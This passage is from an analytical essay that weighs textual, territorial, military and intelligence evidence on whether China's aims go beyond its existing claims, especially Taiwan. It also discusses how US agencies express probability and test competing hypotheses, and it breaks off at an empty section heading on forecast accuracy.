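Another phrase similarly stands in for the line about East and West. In December 2017 Xi told a conference of Chinese ambassadors that the world was undergoing "great changes unseen in a century". China Leadership Monitor's *Chinese Views of U.S. Decline* shows that use of this phrase rose sharply afterwards, and that many Chinese sources link it to a rising East and a declining West. The 32 articles therefore understate how widely the idea circulates. It is less clear what this implies about China's aims,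 because a country can believe a rival is declining without planning to weaken it. Center for Strategic Translation's *How to Recognize and Understand Great Changes of a Century* introduces a discussion among six Chinese scholars, all of whom took the phrase to refer to the fall of the old empires and the rise of the United States and the Soviet Union. Five of them contrasted Western decline with the vitality of developing countries. They disagreed about how hard it would be for China to guide the emerging order, which suggests that guiding it is at least a respectable goal among Chinese academics.

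The amount of foreign news in the *People's Daily* is also a doubtful guide to whether China is turning inward. Mercatus Center's *The Chinese People Are Hearing Less About America* summarises a study of the newspaper from 1993 to 2022 by Li, Zhang, Jiang and Zhong. Foreign news coverage was lower under Xi than under his predecessors, even as Chinese foreign policy became more assertive. The researchers attribute the change more to propaganda strategy than to China's interests abroad.

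Editorials about America give a harsher picture than Xi's speeches do. In *America the Failure?*, Carothers and Freedman (2025) hand-coded 1,761 *People's Daily* editorials about the United States from 2003 to 2022 and found a sustained rise in criticism since 2018. The editorials describe America as a dangerous hegemon abroad, a country with poor values at home, and a power in decline. In a related study covering 2004 to 2023, Carothers collected nearly 7,000 editorials from the four columns he studied and read the 1,776 that mentioned the United States at least four times, looking for anti-American messages. In 2019 and 2020, an editorial with such a message appeared every 3.4 days on average. The share that portrayed America positively stayed low throughout.

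These results contradict Kang and colleagues less directly than they might seem to, because official Chinese discourse can include both a head of state's talk of cooperation at a summit and his party newspaper's attacks on the other side. Carothers thinks the editorials serve largely to make the party's own rule look good by comparison, for instance by contrasting American gun violence and inequality with a China portrayed as harmonious. Their hostility also doesn't show that China plans to expand, since a government that feared American containment would print such editorials, and so would one that meant to push the United States out of Asia.

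### Reading for a strategy

Doshi's book *The Long Game* (2021) uses party texts to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Doshi collected leaders' speeches, memoirs and official compilations, and gave most weight to what top leaders told their own officials rather than measuring how often phrases occur. He also checked whether China's military, economic and diplomatic conduct changed when the instructions did. The book argues that China has followed a three-stage strategy to displace American order. After the Tiananmen protests, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse, Chinese leaders saw the United States as their chief threat and quietly set out to blunt its power over them. After the financial crisis of 2008 they began building their own influence in Asia. From about 2016 they extended the effort to the rest of the world.

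Much of the argument rests on Deng Xiaoping's guideline *tao guang yang hui*, which Americans usually translate as "hide your capabilities and bide your time". Doshi argues that Chinese leaders saw it as suited to a period of weakness and loosened it as American power seemed to fall. In 2009 Hu Jintao, then China's leader, told Chinese diplomats to keep to the guideline but also to "actively" accomplish something.

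An instruction that changes with the balance of power is better evidence of China's intentions than a public assurance. It indicates something about what leaders would do with more power, and a government trying to reassure foreigners would have little reason to invent it. The translation matters a good deal, however, because many Chinese scholars say the guideline just means keeping a low profile. That would be sensible advice even for a country with no plan to act differently once it had more power.

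Scobell and He argue more broadly that scholars write about grand strategy while governments mostly do not, and that a strategy an analyst finds in decades of documents is an interpretation, not an objective fact. Xi has never given a speech about China's grand strategy, and Wang Jisi, a leading Chinese scholar, argued about a decade ago that China did not have one. Scobell and He find leaders' short- and medium-term plans much easier to establish, because speeches and official documents address them directly. Their argument means that the case for a single strategy depends heavily on whether China's conduct changed when Doshi says it did. Doshi could still be right, since a government can act consistently for decades without naming its policy.

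Doshi and Kang's team are also partly arguing about different things, since Doshi's main claim is about influence and the strongest evidence from Kang, Wong and Chan is about territory. China could claim no new land and still want American forces and alliances out of Asia. Xi has been less modest about influence in his speeches than Kang and colleagues suggest. In his report to the party's 2017 congress, he said that by the middle of the century China would be "a global leader in terms of composite national strength and international influence". Any large country might hope for as much, and the sentence does not mention replacing the United States, but it does express an ambition for global leadership in one of the party's most authoritative texts.

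Michael Pillsbury's *The Hundred-Year Marathon* (2015) made the more dramatic claim that China has a secret strategy to replace the United States as the global superpower. Scobell and He refer readers to Johnston's critique of such accounts. In 2019, Johnston argued that the book's Chinese sources often do not support the claims it draws from them. Most American readers, including most officials, cannot check Chinese sources, so such errors can spread widely. Claiming that the strategy is secret also creates a logical problem, because if a lack of published evidence counts as a sign of secrecy, no text could count against the theory.

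People can argue that China has ambitious aims using only public statements. *A Revanchist Chinese Foreign Policy with Xi Jinping's Politics in Command* (2025), for example, starts from what Xi says about ideology. Xi demands strict adherence to his interpretation of Marxism-Leninism and has brought the party back into every part of government and society, under the slogan that it "leads everything". These statements are good evidence that Xi takes ideology seriously, but an ideology of party control at home does not show how ambitious he is abroad.

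### What an inward-looking party might do abroad

Scobell and He, who criticise analysts for inferring aims from capabilities, rely heavily on the 2025 white paper *China's National Security in the New Era*. They call it Beijing's first attempt at a public national security document in the American style. In it, the government puts "political security", meaning the authority and rule of the CCP, at the core of national security, and describes keeping the party in power as "the most fundamental thing". On Taiwan, it repeats that China will never promise to give up the use of force, and adds that it has always striven for peaceful reunification. Scobell and He conclude that Beijing is remarkably inward-looking for a regime that many outsiders believe is bent on dominance.

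A party with domestic priorities can still be dangerous to its neighbours. Denny Roy of the East-West Center, a research institute in Honolulu, wrote in Asia Times that fear for the survival of the new Communist government, more than fear of invasion, was perhaps the crucial consideration when Mao entered the Korean War in 1950. *The Defensive Aggressor* (Chan, 2026), a later work by Kang's co-author Zenobia Chan, treats Beijing's "search for stability" as a cause of global uncertainty. So the white paper is evidence against a plan for world domination, but it is compatible with China using considerable force, particularly over Taiwan, where the party says its own legitimacy is at stake.

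### Would the texts look any different?

A reader commenting under the Pekingnology post raises the main objection to all of this work. The reader argues that countries that became hegemons rarely announced the plan and instead talked about protecting their trade or resisting someone else's empire, as Japan did with its "co-prosperity sphere". The reader suspects that "official discourse would look very similar whether they do or don't" have secret ambitions, without accusing China of having them. If so, the texts as a whole are about equally likely either way and should hardly change analysts' views. Roy makes the same point with present-day cases, noting that Chinese officials do not announce cyberattacks or the detention of foreigners as political hostages either.

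Kang and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that American leaders of both parties talk openly about primacy, so ambitious governments do sometimes admit their ambitions. But the United States already has primacy, while a rising power has reason to keep quiet because, as Yoder argues, stronger states might block its rise.

The objection seems right about general assurances. China's leaders have promised for decades that they will "never seek hegemony", and they would say so whether their aims were limited or expansive. The objection is weaker about territorial claims. A government that wants its people to fight for a place usually has to persuade them that the place is theirs, and the commenter concedes that aggressive powers have talked beforehand of reuniting a people or reclaiming lost territory. China's leaders constantly talk this way about Taiwan. If they were preparing to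 conquer the Philippines, a similar story about the Philippines would probably begin to appear in newspapers and schoolbooks, but Kang and colleagues found little sign of expansive goals in the texts they studied. This is modest evidence against conquest beyond present claims, at least in the near future, but almost no evidence about dominance without conquest. Roy worries that Beijing will use its military and economic weight to gain a veto over its neighbours' policies, which it could do without preparing the public.

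Pekingnology complains that analysts treat hawkish Chinese statements as sincere and peaceful ones as lies, and asks what principle could justify this. One principle is that any state would promise peace, but a state with limited aims would seldom make threats that go beyond its known claims. This justifies giving extra weight only to statements that go beyond those claims. Threats over Taiwan do not, because China already claims the island and would be expected to make them whether its aims were limited or broader.

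Kang and colleagues defend their sources mainly by arguing that Beijing teaches the same peaceful message at home, so leaders evidently want their people to believe it, whether or not they do themselves. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, replies that this "does not solve the issue", since what China's leaders want the public to believe may not be what they believe. In his view, the study measures what China says it wants. His reply is sound if the question is whether leaders are sincere. Pekingnology argues instead that a message taught to 1.4 billion people constrains leaders, because contradicting it later would hurt them politically. This could be true even if they never believed the message.

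Teng and Chen (2021) reported that China's education ministry was putting Xi's political thought into the curriculum from primary school to graduate programmes. But there are reasons to doubt that this teaching would restrain Xi much. The party can rewrite the textbooks, and it already adjusts its message when convenient. Carothers found that anti-American editorials became less common in 2015 and 2017, when Beijing wanted to reset relations, and again around Xi's summit with Joe Biden in November 2023. This evidence is only suggestive, because changing the tone towards one country is easier than reversing a national self-image. The public also does not simply absorb what it reads. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *One Sentiment, Multiple Interpretations*, compared the *People's Daily* with posts on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, from 2011 to 2022, and found that both had turned against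 the United States but criticised it in quite different ways.

More importantly, Xi could start a war without appearing to contradict the lesson. China's military doctrine is "active defence", and its 2019 defence white paper repeats Mao's line that "we will not attack unless we are attacked". Scobell and He observe that Beijing invariably blames Washington for starting any crisis between them. Citizens who have learned that China only ever responds would probably believe an official claim that a new war was a response. Giving up the claim to Taiwan would be far harder to explain to them, so these lessons probably do more to stop Xi from abandoning Taiwan than to stop him from going further.

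## Evidence from China's territorial and military conduct

A government risks or gives up more by seizing a reef or ceding a valley than by printing an editorial, so China's conduct should be better evidence of its aims than its newspapers. But conduct can help distinguish aims limited to China's present claims from wider ones only where the two would lead China to act differently. If its aims are limited, its claims should have stayed much the same as it grew rich, and its armed forces should have fought mainly over places it claimed. If its aims are wider, new claims should have appeared as its power grew, and it should have become less willing to settle old ones. In either case, China might press its existing claims harder once it had the ships to do so, which is most of what its neighbours have complained about in the past fifteen years.

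### Twenty-three disputes

M. Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at MIT, compiled a widely used record of China's disputes over land. *Power Shifts and Escalation* (Fravel 2008) counts 23 between 1949 and 2005. China offered concessions in 17 of them and used force in six. Fravel counted an occupation, blockade, raid, clash or war as force if China committed at least a battalion or its naval equivalent, and included smaller clashes only if China took land. By this definition, China used force 16 times.

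| Dispute | When China used force |
|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1950–54, 1954, 1955, 1958, 1995–96 |
| Border with India | 1959–61, 1962, 1967, 1986 |
| Land border with Vietnam | 1980, 1981, 1984 |
| Spratly Islands | 1988, 1994 |
| Paracel Islands | 1974 |
| Eastern border with the Soviet Union | 1969 |

The concessions were large. In earlier work, Fravel found that China usually received less than half of the contested land. In its dispute with Tajikistan over about 28,000 square kilometres, China settled for roughly 1,000. Taffer, in *No longer the status quo?*, notes that more than half of the 17 settlements came after 1991, when China's economy was growing quickly and the Soviet collapse had left it with weak new neighbours in Central Asia. A state seeking as much land as possible would probably have pushed harder. Yoder's warning that a rising power behaves well while it is weak applies here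 too, but boundary treaties are better evidence of intentions than speeches because they are much harder to take back.

The settled disputes are a poorer guide to those still open. Good Authority's *Mike Pompeo criticized China for not respecting its neighbors' territorial integrity* lists six that remained in 2020: Taiwan, the borders with India and Bhutan, and three island groups. Most of the settled disputes concerned remote borderlands with large ethnic minorities. Fravel argues that China's leaders cared more about keeping control inside the frontier there than about moving the frontier outwards. He classes Taiwan separately, with Hong Kong and Macao, as part of the Chinese homeland, and China has never offered to give up any of that territory.

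Fravel also estimates that China has used force to seize less than 3% of the land it has contested. Restraint explains part of this low share. But by his figures, Taiwan and the Indian border make up about two-thirds of the contested area, and China lacked the means to conquer Taiwan throughout the period. His estimate also leaves out the land claimed by India that Chinese troops occupied in 1950, before the two sides had defined their claims.

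### When China has fought

Fravel explains the timing of the use of force by changes in each side's bargaining power, which depends on how much of the disputed land it holds and whether its forces can reach the rest. When a rival strengthens its position, leaders may conclude that waiting will only make things worse. They then use force to show resolve or to seize land while they can.

The Taiwan crisis of 1954 followed this course. The United States had been supplying fighter aircraft to the Nationalist government on the island, and the two were openly discussing a defence treaty. In July, Mao told the Politburo that China had to find a way to stop the treaty. In September, Chinese artillery began shelling Jinmen, a Nationalist-held island just off the mainland coast. Washington and Taipei still signed the treaty in December. In 1995 and 1996, the trigger was democratisation on Taiwan, which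 increased support for formal independence and which Beijing believed Washington was encouraging.

On land, China has used force only against neighbours strong enough to threaten its position, namely India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam. An expansionist power would be more likely to attack weak neighbours. This is good evidence about China's intentions in the decades when it was poor, but weaker evidence about its intentions now that it has the world's largest navy by number of ships.

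The table omits two of China's biggest wars. Fravel excludes the 1979 invasion of Vietnam because its main purpose was to deter Soviet and Vietnamese expansion in Southeast Asia, and the Korean War was not a dispute over Chinese territory. In both wars, China sent large armies into a neighbouring country to influence what happened there, and later withdrew them. They are large exceptions to the prediction that China fights over what it claims. Neither looks like a war of conquest, but both show that China may invade a neighbour even when it does not want the neighbour's land.

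### New claims and old ones since 2005

In late 2013 China began dredging sand onto seven reefs in the Spratly Islands. It created about 13 square kilometres of land and built long runways on three of the reefs, including Mischief Reef, which it had occupied in 1994. Xi said at the White House in 2015 that China did not intend to militarise the islands, but it later put missiles on them. This is a good reason to discount verbal assurances, but it is not evidence of a new territorial aim, because the line that Chinese maps draw around most of the South China Sea dates from the 1940s, before the Communists took power. Although Fravel's data often support the milder view of China, Fravel and Glaser (2022), in *How Much Risk Should the United States Run*, write of China's "efforts to dominate the South China Sea" and recommend that Washington keep up its present level of resistance.

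In 2020, Chinese troops moved into areas along the Indian border that Indian soldiers had been patrolling. That June the two sides fought with clubs and stones in the Galwan Valley, and 20 Indian and at least four Chinese soldiers died, the first deaths in a clash on the border in 45 years. The standoff eased only in October 2024, when the two governments agreed on patrols. The clash fits Fravel's account, because India had been building roads near the line and he lists road building among the moves that can make a rival feel it is losing ground. China had also claimed the land for decades.

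The case that looks most like a new claim on land is in Bhutan. In 2020 China objected to international funding for a wildlife sanctuary at Sakteng, in the east of the country, saying the area was disputed. Earlier border talks had covered only the west and the north, and Bhutan said it had never heard of the claim. The area is small, and Beijing may have wanted a bargaining chip for the western sector, which matters more to it. Still, China raised the claim when it was far stronger than before, which fits the expansionist reading.

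More recently, in June 2026, China began what it calls "law enforcement" patrols off Taiwan's east coast, according to MarineLink's *Taiwan Holds Anti-Blockade Naval Drill* (2026). Connell's *Strait Snapshot, October 2026 Update* (2026) reports that in October China's foreign ministry said the country had an exclusive economic zone, the area in which a coastal state controls fishing and seabed resources, east of the island. Beijing can base this zone on its existing claim to Taiwan without claiming more territory. But Japan and the Philippines have their own zones nearby, so enforcing the claim to Taiwan brings China's coast guard into waters that matter to them too.

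China made few new claims in the years when its power grew most, namely Sakteng and the waters east of Taiwan. The record on land moderately favours the irredentist reading.

### Pressure short of war

China has become much more aggressive around its existing territorial claims. Chinese military flights near Taiwan rose from 380 in 2020 to more than 5,700 in 2025, according to a count by Taiwan's ruling party published in Taipei Times (2026). Jamestown Foundation's *Military Implications of PLA Aircraft Incursions in Taiwan’s Airspace 2024* found that the number of days on which Chinese aircraft crossed the median line, the informal boundary down the middle of the Taiwan Strait, rose from 240 in 2021 to 313 in 2024. In 2023 the Pentagon reported more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade.

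China's drills around Taiwan have come to resemble a blockade. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) describe the exercise Justice Mission 2025 in *Tracking China’s Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025*, a study for the Washington think tank CSIS. The exercise began on 29 December, after the United States had agreed to sell Taiwan weapons worth $11.1 billion, a record. The PLA marked out zones around the island's main ports, some reaching into its territorial waters. Twenty-seven rockets landed in the sea north of the port of Keelung, and the exercise disrupted 857 international flights. Fravel counted China's missile tests of March 1996 as a use of force because they effectively blockaded two Taiwanese ports. By that standard, Justice Mission 2025 was at least a borderline use of force.

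China has put similar pressure on the Philippines and Japan. In June 2024 Chinese forces rammed and boarded a Philippine navy boat at Second Thomas Shoal and damaged it with knives and axes. After the two governments reached an agreement about that shoal in July, the pressure moved to Scarborough Shoal, where China's coast guard more than doubled its presence in 2025. In December 2025 Chinese fighters locked their radars onto Japanese jets, weeks after Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese naval attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. *U.S. China Security and Foreign Affairs Year in Review* (2025), from the US congressional commission on China (USCC), also lists sabotage of undersea cables near Taiwan and in the Baltic Sea, and growing cyberattacks on the United States.

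In 2026 the flights fell while activity at sea grew. Connell counted 2,264 military flights around Taiwan in the first ten months, about half as many as a year earlier. Sightings of Chinese coast guard and other official ships reached 165 in October, compared with no more than 46 in any month from January to May. In early November, China massed more than 100 naval and coast guard vessels in the region without announcing an exercise, according to an unnamed Taiwanese security official. The official believed that the deployment was larger than Justice Mission 2025 and that ships from three regional commands were rehearsing for more than a blockade (Lee and Blanchard 2026, *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in ‘silent intimidation’ of Taiwan, officials say*). Beijing said only that its aircraft carrier was on "routine" exercises. That same month, Xi gave a major speech urging peaceful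 reunification and did not mention force.

Almost all of this took place around Taiwan, the disputed reefs and the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. The locations fit the view that China's aims are limited to its claims, and the intensity is compatible with either limited or broader aims. A few episodes were far from any territory China claims. In February 2025, for example, three Chinese warships held live-fire drills in the Tasman Sea, between Australia and New Zealand, with so little warning that dozens of airliners had to divert. This suggests interests beyond Taiwan, though navies of countries that don't seek to expand also train far from home.

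### Spending, warheads, bases and allies

China's military budget is large and has grown for 31 years in a row, but it does little to show which of the two readings is right. The Swedish research institute SIPRI (2026) estimates that China spent $336 billion in 2025, 7.4% more than in 2024 and 62% more than in 2016. The United States spent 2.8 times as much. China's spending has stayed at about 1.7% of its economy throughout the decade, compared with 3.1% for the United States and 7.5% for Russia. Governments preparing for conquest tend to raise that share, as Nazi Germany did from a few percent in 1933 to more than 15% by 1938. China's steady share is slight evidence against a plan for large-scale war in the near future, but not against a longer-term plan, because a constant share of a fast-growing economy still pays for a larger navy each year.

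The nuclear build-up is even less useful for distinguishing between these interpretations of China's intentions. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at about 620 warheads, growing faster than any other country's. The Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 by 2030, according to *China Report*, a summary by NGAUS, the association of American National Guard officers. That would still be only about a quarter of the American or Russian stockpile. A government would want more warheads whether it feared an American first strike, hoped to deter Washington from intervening in a planned invasion of Taiwan, or wanted to dominate Asia.

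Aircraft carriers are more informative. The Pentagon says China plans to have nine by 2035, against 11 in the American fleet today. China hardly needs nine carriers to attack Taiwan, which is within easy reach of mainland airfields. Carriers could help to keep American ships away from the island, and Taiwan's defence minister described the Liaoning's recent exercises in the western Pacific that way. But nine is a lot for that job, which is some evidence that China wants a navy with global reach. The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025) nevertheless places China's present military focus on the first island chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines and beyond.

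China acknowledges one overseas base, which it opened in Djibouti in 2017. Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, highlights the Pentagon's finding that a second facility, at Ream in Cambodia, is now operating. Cambodia and China call it a joint support and training centre. The United States has well over a hundred bases abroad. China's only formal defence treaty is with North Korea, and China held six joint exercises with Russia in 2025, down from 14 the year before. A country that was about to replace the United States as the leading military power would probably have more bases and allies than this. The lack of bases and allies is weaker evidence about Asia, because Chinese forces can reach most of the region from home.

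### Would Taiwan be the first step?

The main argument that China would expand further comes from Elbridge Colby, and Kang and colleagues set out to rebut his claim about the Philippines and Vietnam. In his 2021 book *The Strategy of Denial*, Colby argues that China wants to dominate Asia and that its best strategy is to take on the weaker members of an American-led coalition one at a time, avoiding a war with all its opponents at once. Taiwan would come first because it is close, lacks a defence treaty with Washington and sits in the middle of the island chain. If China held Taiwan, its ships and aircraft could operate from the island's east coast into the open Pacific. Other Asian governments, having watched the United States fail to protect Taiwan, would doubt its promises and make terms with Beijing. The Philippines or Vietnam would then be easier targets.

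Much of this is about China's opportunities. Taking Taiwan would put China in a better position against the Philippines whatever its leaders wanted. Colby deliberately plans against the adversary's best strategy, which is sensible for a defence planner but does not show that China's leaders have adopted that strategy. To show that, he needs the claim that China seeks regional dominance.

Realists expect China's aims to expand because, they argue, a state's interests grow with its power. Fravel himself notes that rapid growth has historically led states to redefine and expand their foreign interests. Mearsheimer expects China to try to dominate Asia as the United States came to dominate the Western Hemisphere, and the American record in the 1890s is a reason to doubt a rising power's current claims. By then the United States had the world's largest economy. In 1895 its secretary of state told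 Britain that the United States was "practically sovereign on this continent". In December 1897 President McKinley told Congress that annexing Cuba by force would be "criminal aggression". Within about a year he had gone to war with Spain, annexed Hawaii and secured a treaty giving the United States the Philippines, to which it had never had a claim.

The same history is less alarming after 1898, when the United States annexed little territory even though its power kept growing and its neighbours stayed weak. Instead, it sent troops into Caribbean countries, chose some of their governments and kept rival powers out. If China follows the American path, its neighbours should worry more about losing control of their foreign policy than about losing territory. China would also find conquest harder than the United States did in 1898, because it is surrounded by nuclear powers and American allies,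 while the United States fought a declining Spanish empire.

Japan's history fits Colby's sequence better. Japan took Korea, then Manchuria, partly to protect Korea, and then much of northern China, partly to protect Manchuria. But West Germany and Japan became rich again after 1945 and took no land, while American troops were stationed on their soil. Growth gives a state the means to expand, but whether it expands also depends on other conditions.

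Kang and his co-authors reply that Taiwan is a special case, because China's claim to the island rests on identity and history, not strategy, and that it is not "the first in a list of targets". If they are right, China's motive for taking Taiwan would be satisfied once it had the island. China's conduct toward Vietnam is some evidence for their view. China invaded Vietnam in 1979 and left, and in 1999 the two countries signed a treaty settling their land border. Their remaining dispute is over islands and waters, as is China's dispute with the Philippines. China has not fought a major war since 1979, although its navy clashed with Vietnam's in the Spratlys in 1988.

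They also argue that East Asian states show no particular fear of China, but the evidence is mixed. Japan's military spending as a share of GDP in 2025 was its highest since 1958, and Taiwan's military spending had its largest annual rise since at least 1988. Vietnam, however, spends a smaller share of its GDP on defence than it did in 2016, although it is supposed to be among the countries most threatened by China.

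China's territorial claims have been stable for forty years, but this is weaker evidence of limited aims than it seems. For most of that time, China could not have taken land across the sea from anyone who had American help. Its navy became able to operate far from the coast only recently, so there have been perhaps ten or fifteen years in which its conduct could have revealed wider aims.

### Constant aims and a greater tolerance for risk

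In one of the letters, Doshi and colleagues take a position between the two readings. They argue that even if Beijing's goals have not changed, its "operational tempo and risk tolerance have risen as its capabilities have grown". They also complain that Kang, Wong and Chan overlooked China's open clashes with its neighbours.

A country can sail more often because it has more ships, without its leaders becoming any bolder. Radar locks, boardings with axes and rockets landing near a busy port are better evidence of boldness than the number of voyages, because each could have killed someone and started a crisis that Beijing did not control. Most of these incidents are recent, which supports the letter.

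China has also shown signs of caution. It fired missiles over Taiwan during its August 2022 exercise but not during Justice Mission 2025. Chinese ships were near the Senkakus on 357 days in 2025 but entered the islands' territorial waters less often than in either of the two previous years. Chinese flights around Taiwan almost stopped while Xi was in Washington in September 2026. Leaders who can reduce military pressure for a summit are probably choosing which risks to take. This gives some reassurance that China won't escalate through careless policy, but less that its forces will avoid collisions. In August 2025 a Chinese destroyer collided with a Chinese coast guard ship during a confrontation with the Philippines, which Beijing cannot have planned.

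The third view fits the evidence since 2013 better than either of the others does alone. On this view, rougher behaviour does not prove wider aims, since China may be pursuing the same claims more forcefully.

### How limited aims could still cause a major war

A country with limited territorial aims can still end up in a war, as Argentina did in 1982 when it wanted only the Falkland Islands from Britain. If China wanted only Taiwan, it could start a far larger war, because the United States might fight to defend the island, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Chinese commanders who expected the United States to fight would have reason to strike American bases in Japan at the outset, which would bring Japan into the war. China's other claims also involve American treaty allies. A Chinese attack on a Philippine ship at Scarborough Shoal could oblige the United States to respond,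 even though neither country would otherwise think a reef worth a war.

Compromise over Taiwan is unusually difficult. China could divide a mountain range with Tajikistan, but it regards Taiwan as indivisible, and the people who live there reject its claim. Fravel's findings suggest that the risk of war rises when Beijing thinks its chances of gaining the island are getting worse. Washington intends its arms sales and official visits as deterrence, but Beijing may see them as similar to the moves that preceded the shelling of 1954. Many American officials believe the military balance is also shifting in China's favour, and they point to 2027 as a date for PLA readiness. If they are right about the balance, Chinese leaders could be confident of winning a war now and pessimistic about gaining Taiwan by waiting. They could then decide to fight even if they wanted nothing beyond the island.

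## Intelligence estimates and how accurate they are

The 2027 date comes from American intelligence agencies, which learned of an order Xi had given the PLA. Over the next five years, officials, generals and journalists restated the order in their own words. Intelligence analysts can use intercepted messages and secret informants, which scholars cannot, so their judgments about China's plans deserve attention. But the public sees little of the evidence, and agencies rarely publish how often their judgments are right.

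### How agencies make an estimate

The US intelligence community has eighteen organisations, including the CIA, the National Security Agency and the intelligence branches of the armed forces. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates them. ODNI (2025) testified to the Senate that their joint assessment draws on secretly collected intelligence, open sources, information from private companies and analysts' expertise.

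Satellite photographs can show how many landing craft are in a Chinese port, but not what Xi means to do with them. An intercepted call or an informant in Beijing might reveal his intentions, though the speaker could be guessing, boasting or lying. Very few people know Xi's plans first-hand, so most reports about them probably reach analysts second- or third-hand.

The most formal product of the US intelligence agencies is a National Intelligence Estimate. An officer of the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts who report to the Director of National Intelligence, sets the questions and oversees a draft. Analysts from the agencies review the draft together and argue about its wording. An agency that still disagrees can add a dissent to the text, and the agency heads approve the final version. This process catches errors, because one agency may know that another's informant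 is unreliable. It also tempts people to settle on wording vague enough for everyone to accept.

Most U.S. intelligence estimates stay secret. The main public document is the Annual Threat Assessment, which the director of national intelligence sends to Congress each year. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), which the National Intelligence Council prepared with all the intelligence agencies, covers the whole world in 34 pages and gives little of the reasoning behind its conclusions.

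US intelligence analysts must follow ICD 203, a directive published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Congress had demanded better standards in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. The directive requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate information from assumptions, consider rival explanations and explain any change from earlier judgments. They must not shape a judgment to suit a policy. An independent official, the ombuds, hears complaints about bias and politicisation.

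The rule about assumptions helps to expose mirror-imaging, the error of assuming that a rival thinks as one does. An American who thinks invading Taiwan would be a reckless gamble may conclude, without evidence, that Xi thinks so too. In the 2026 assessment, the agencies wrote that Chinese officials recognise that an invasion would be "extremely challenging". The public version does not show whether the agencies learned this from what Chinese officials told one another, which would make it valuable evidence, or inferred it from American war games, which would be mirror-imaging.

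### Probability and confidence

In 1951 Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates in the 1950s and 1960s, helped write that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". He later asked the colleagues who had agreed to that sentence what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. ICD 203 addresses this problem by giving each permitted phrase a numerical range.

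| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts may also state their confidence in a judgment as high, moderate or low. Confidence reflects the quality of the evidence and reasoning, not how likely the event is. An analyst with one good informant might judge an event 70% likely but have low confidence in that estimate, because a second informant could change it substantially. The directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse them.

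Readers and analysts still confuse likelihood with confidence. In a 2019 paper that the government later released, researchers at the National Intelligence University (2024) gave the example of an analyst who writes that Sylvania "almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow" and then declares low confidence in the judgment. They called this nonsensical, since an analyst with poor evidence should not be almost certain. They also found that agencies disagreed about what should count towards confidence, and that most intelligence reports seemed to default to "moderate". They asked whether the agencies should keep using confidence levels.

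In the 2026 assessment, the agencies wrote that Beijing "probably" would keep seeking to set the conditions for unification "short of conflict" during 2026. By the directive's table, "probably" means 55% to 80%, which leaves more room for other outcomes than many readers would assume, although those include a milder policy as well as a war. Some of the assessment's most important sentences on China have neither a probability word nor a confidence level. One is the better-known judgment that Chinese leaders had no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027, about which the agencies might have been 60% sure or 95% sure. Another says, without qualification, that China prefers unification without force, while Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that China "likely prefers" it (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, 2026).

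### Testing rival explanations

Analysts, like other people, tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to counter this habit. An analyst using it lists every plausible explanation and every item of evidence, then checks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. Items that fit all the explanations don't help the analyst choose between them. The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most evidence for it. Finally, the analyst checks how much the conclusion depends on one or two items and lists future events that would change it.

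This simplified example applies the method to the 2027 date.

| Evidence | Xi has decided to invade in 2027 | Xi wants the option but has not decided | 2027 is a general target unconnected with Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported order to be ready to invade by 2027 | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Xi's private denial that any such plan exists | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
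| Drills that rehearse a blockade of Taiwan | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Recent purges of senior PLA commanders | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |

Xi would deny having a plan whether or not he had one, so his denial is not evidence either way. The order to be ready counts against the idea that 2027 has nothing to do with Taiwan, but Xi could have given it whether he had decided on war or only wanted the option. In the table, only the purges distinguish between those two possibilities, on the theory that no leader wrecks his high command just before a war. Someone who thinks Xi is removing commanders he would not trust in a war would rate the purges differently, and the table would then contain no case against a 2027 invasion.

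The middle explanation, that Xi wants an option, does best partly because it is so vague that almost anything he did would be consistent with it. The table also lists the order and the drills separately, though both may follow from one military programme. It marks evidence only as consistent or inconsistent, which is cruder than using a likelihood ratio.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested whether analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) improves judgment. They randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use ACH or not on a problem whose correct probabilities could be calculated. Analysts trained in ACH did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced their bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate.

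Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami had reported a similar result in 2018. Analysts recently trained in ACH were slightly less accurate than untrained colleagues, although better at judging which information was useful. Martha Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH had no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) compared it with a procedure that led people step by step through Bayes' rule. Neither method made people more accurate or helped them handle overlapping evidence, the problem raised by the order and the drills.

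Simple arithmetic worked much better. In the 2018 study, the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts. This cut the average error by 61%. The exercises were short and artificial, and because some of the researchers worked on several of these studies, the independent evidence is limited. ACH may still help a team record its reasoning for others to check. But the results suggest that an agency should ask several analysts for separate numbers and average them before they meet to agree on wording.

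### How often forecasts come true

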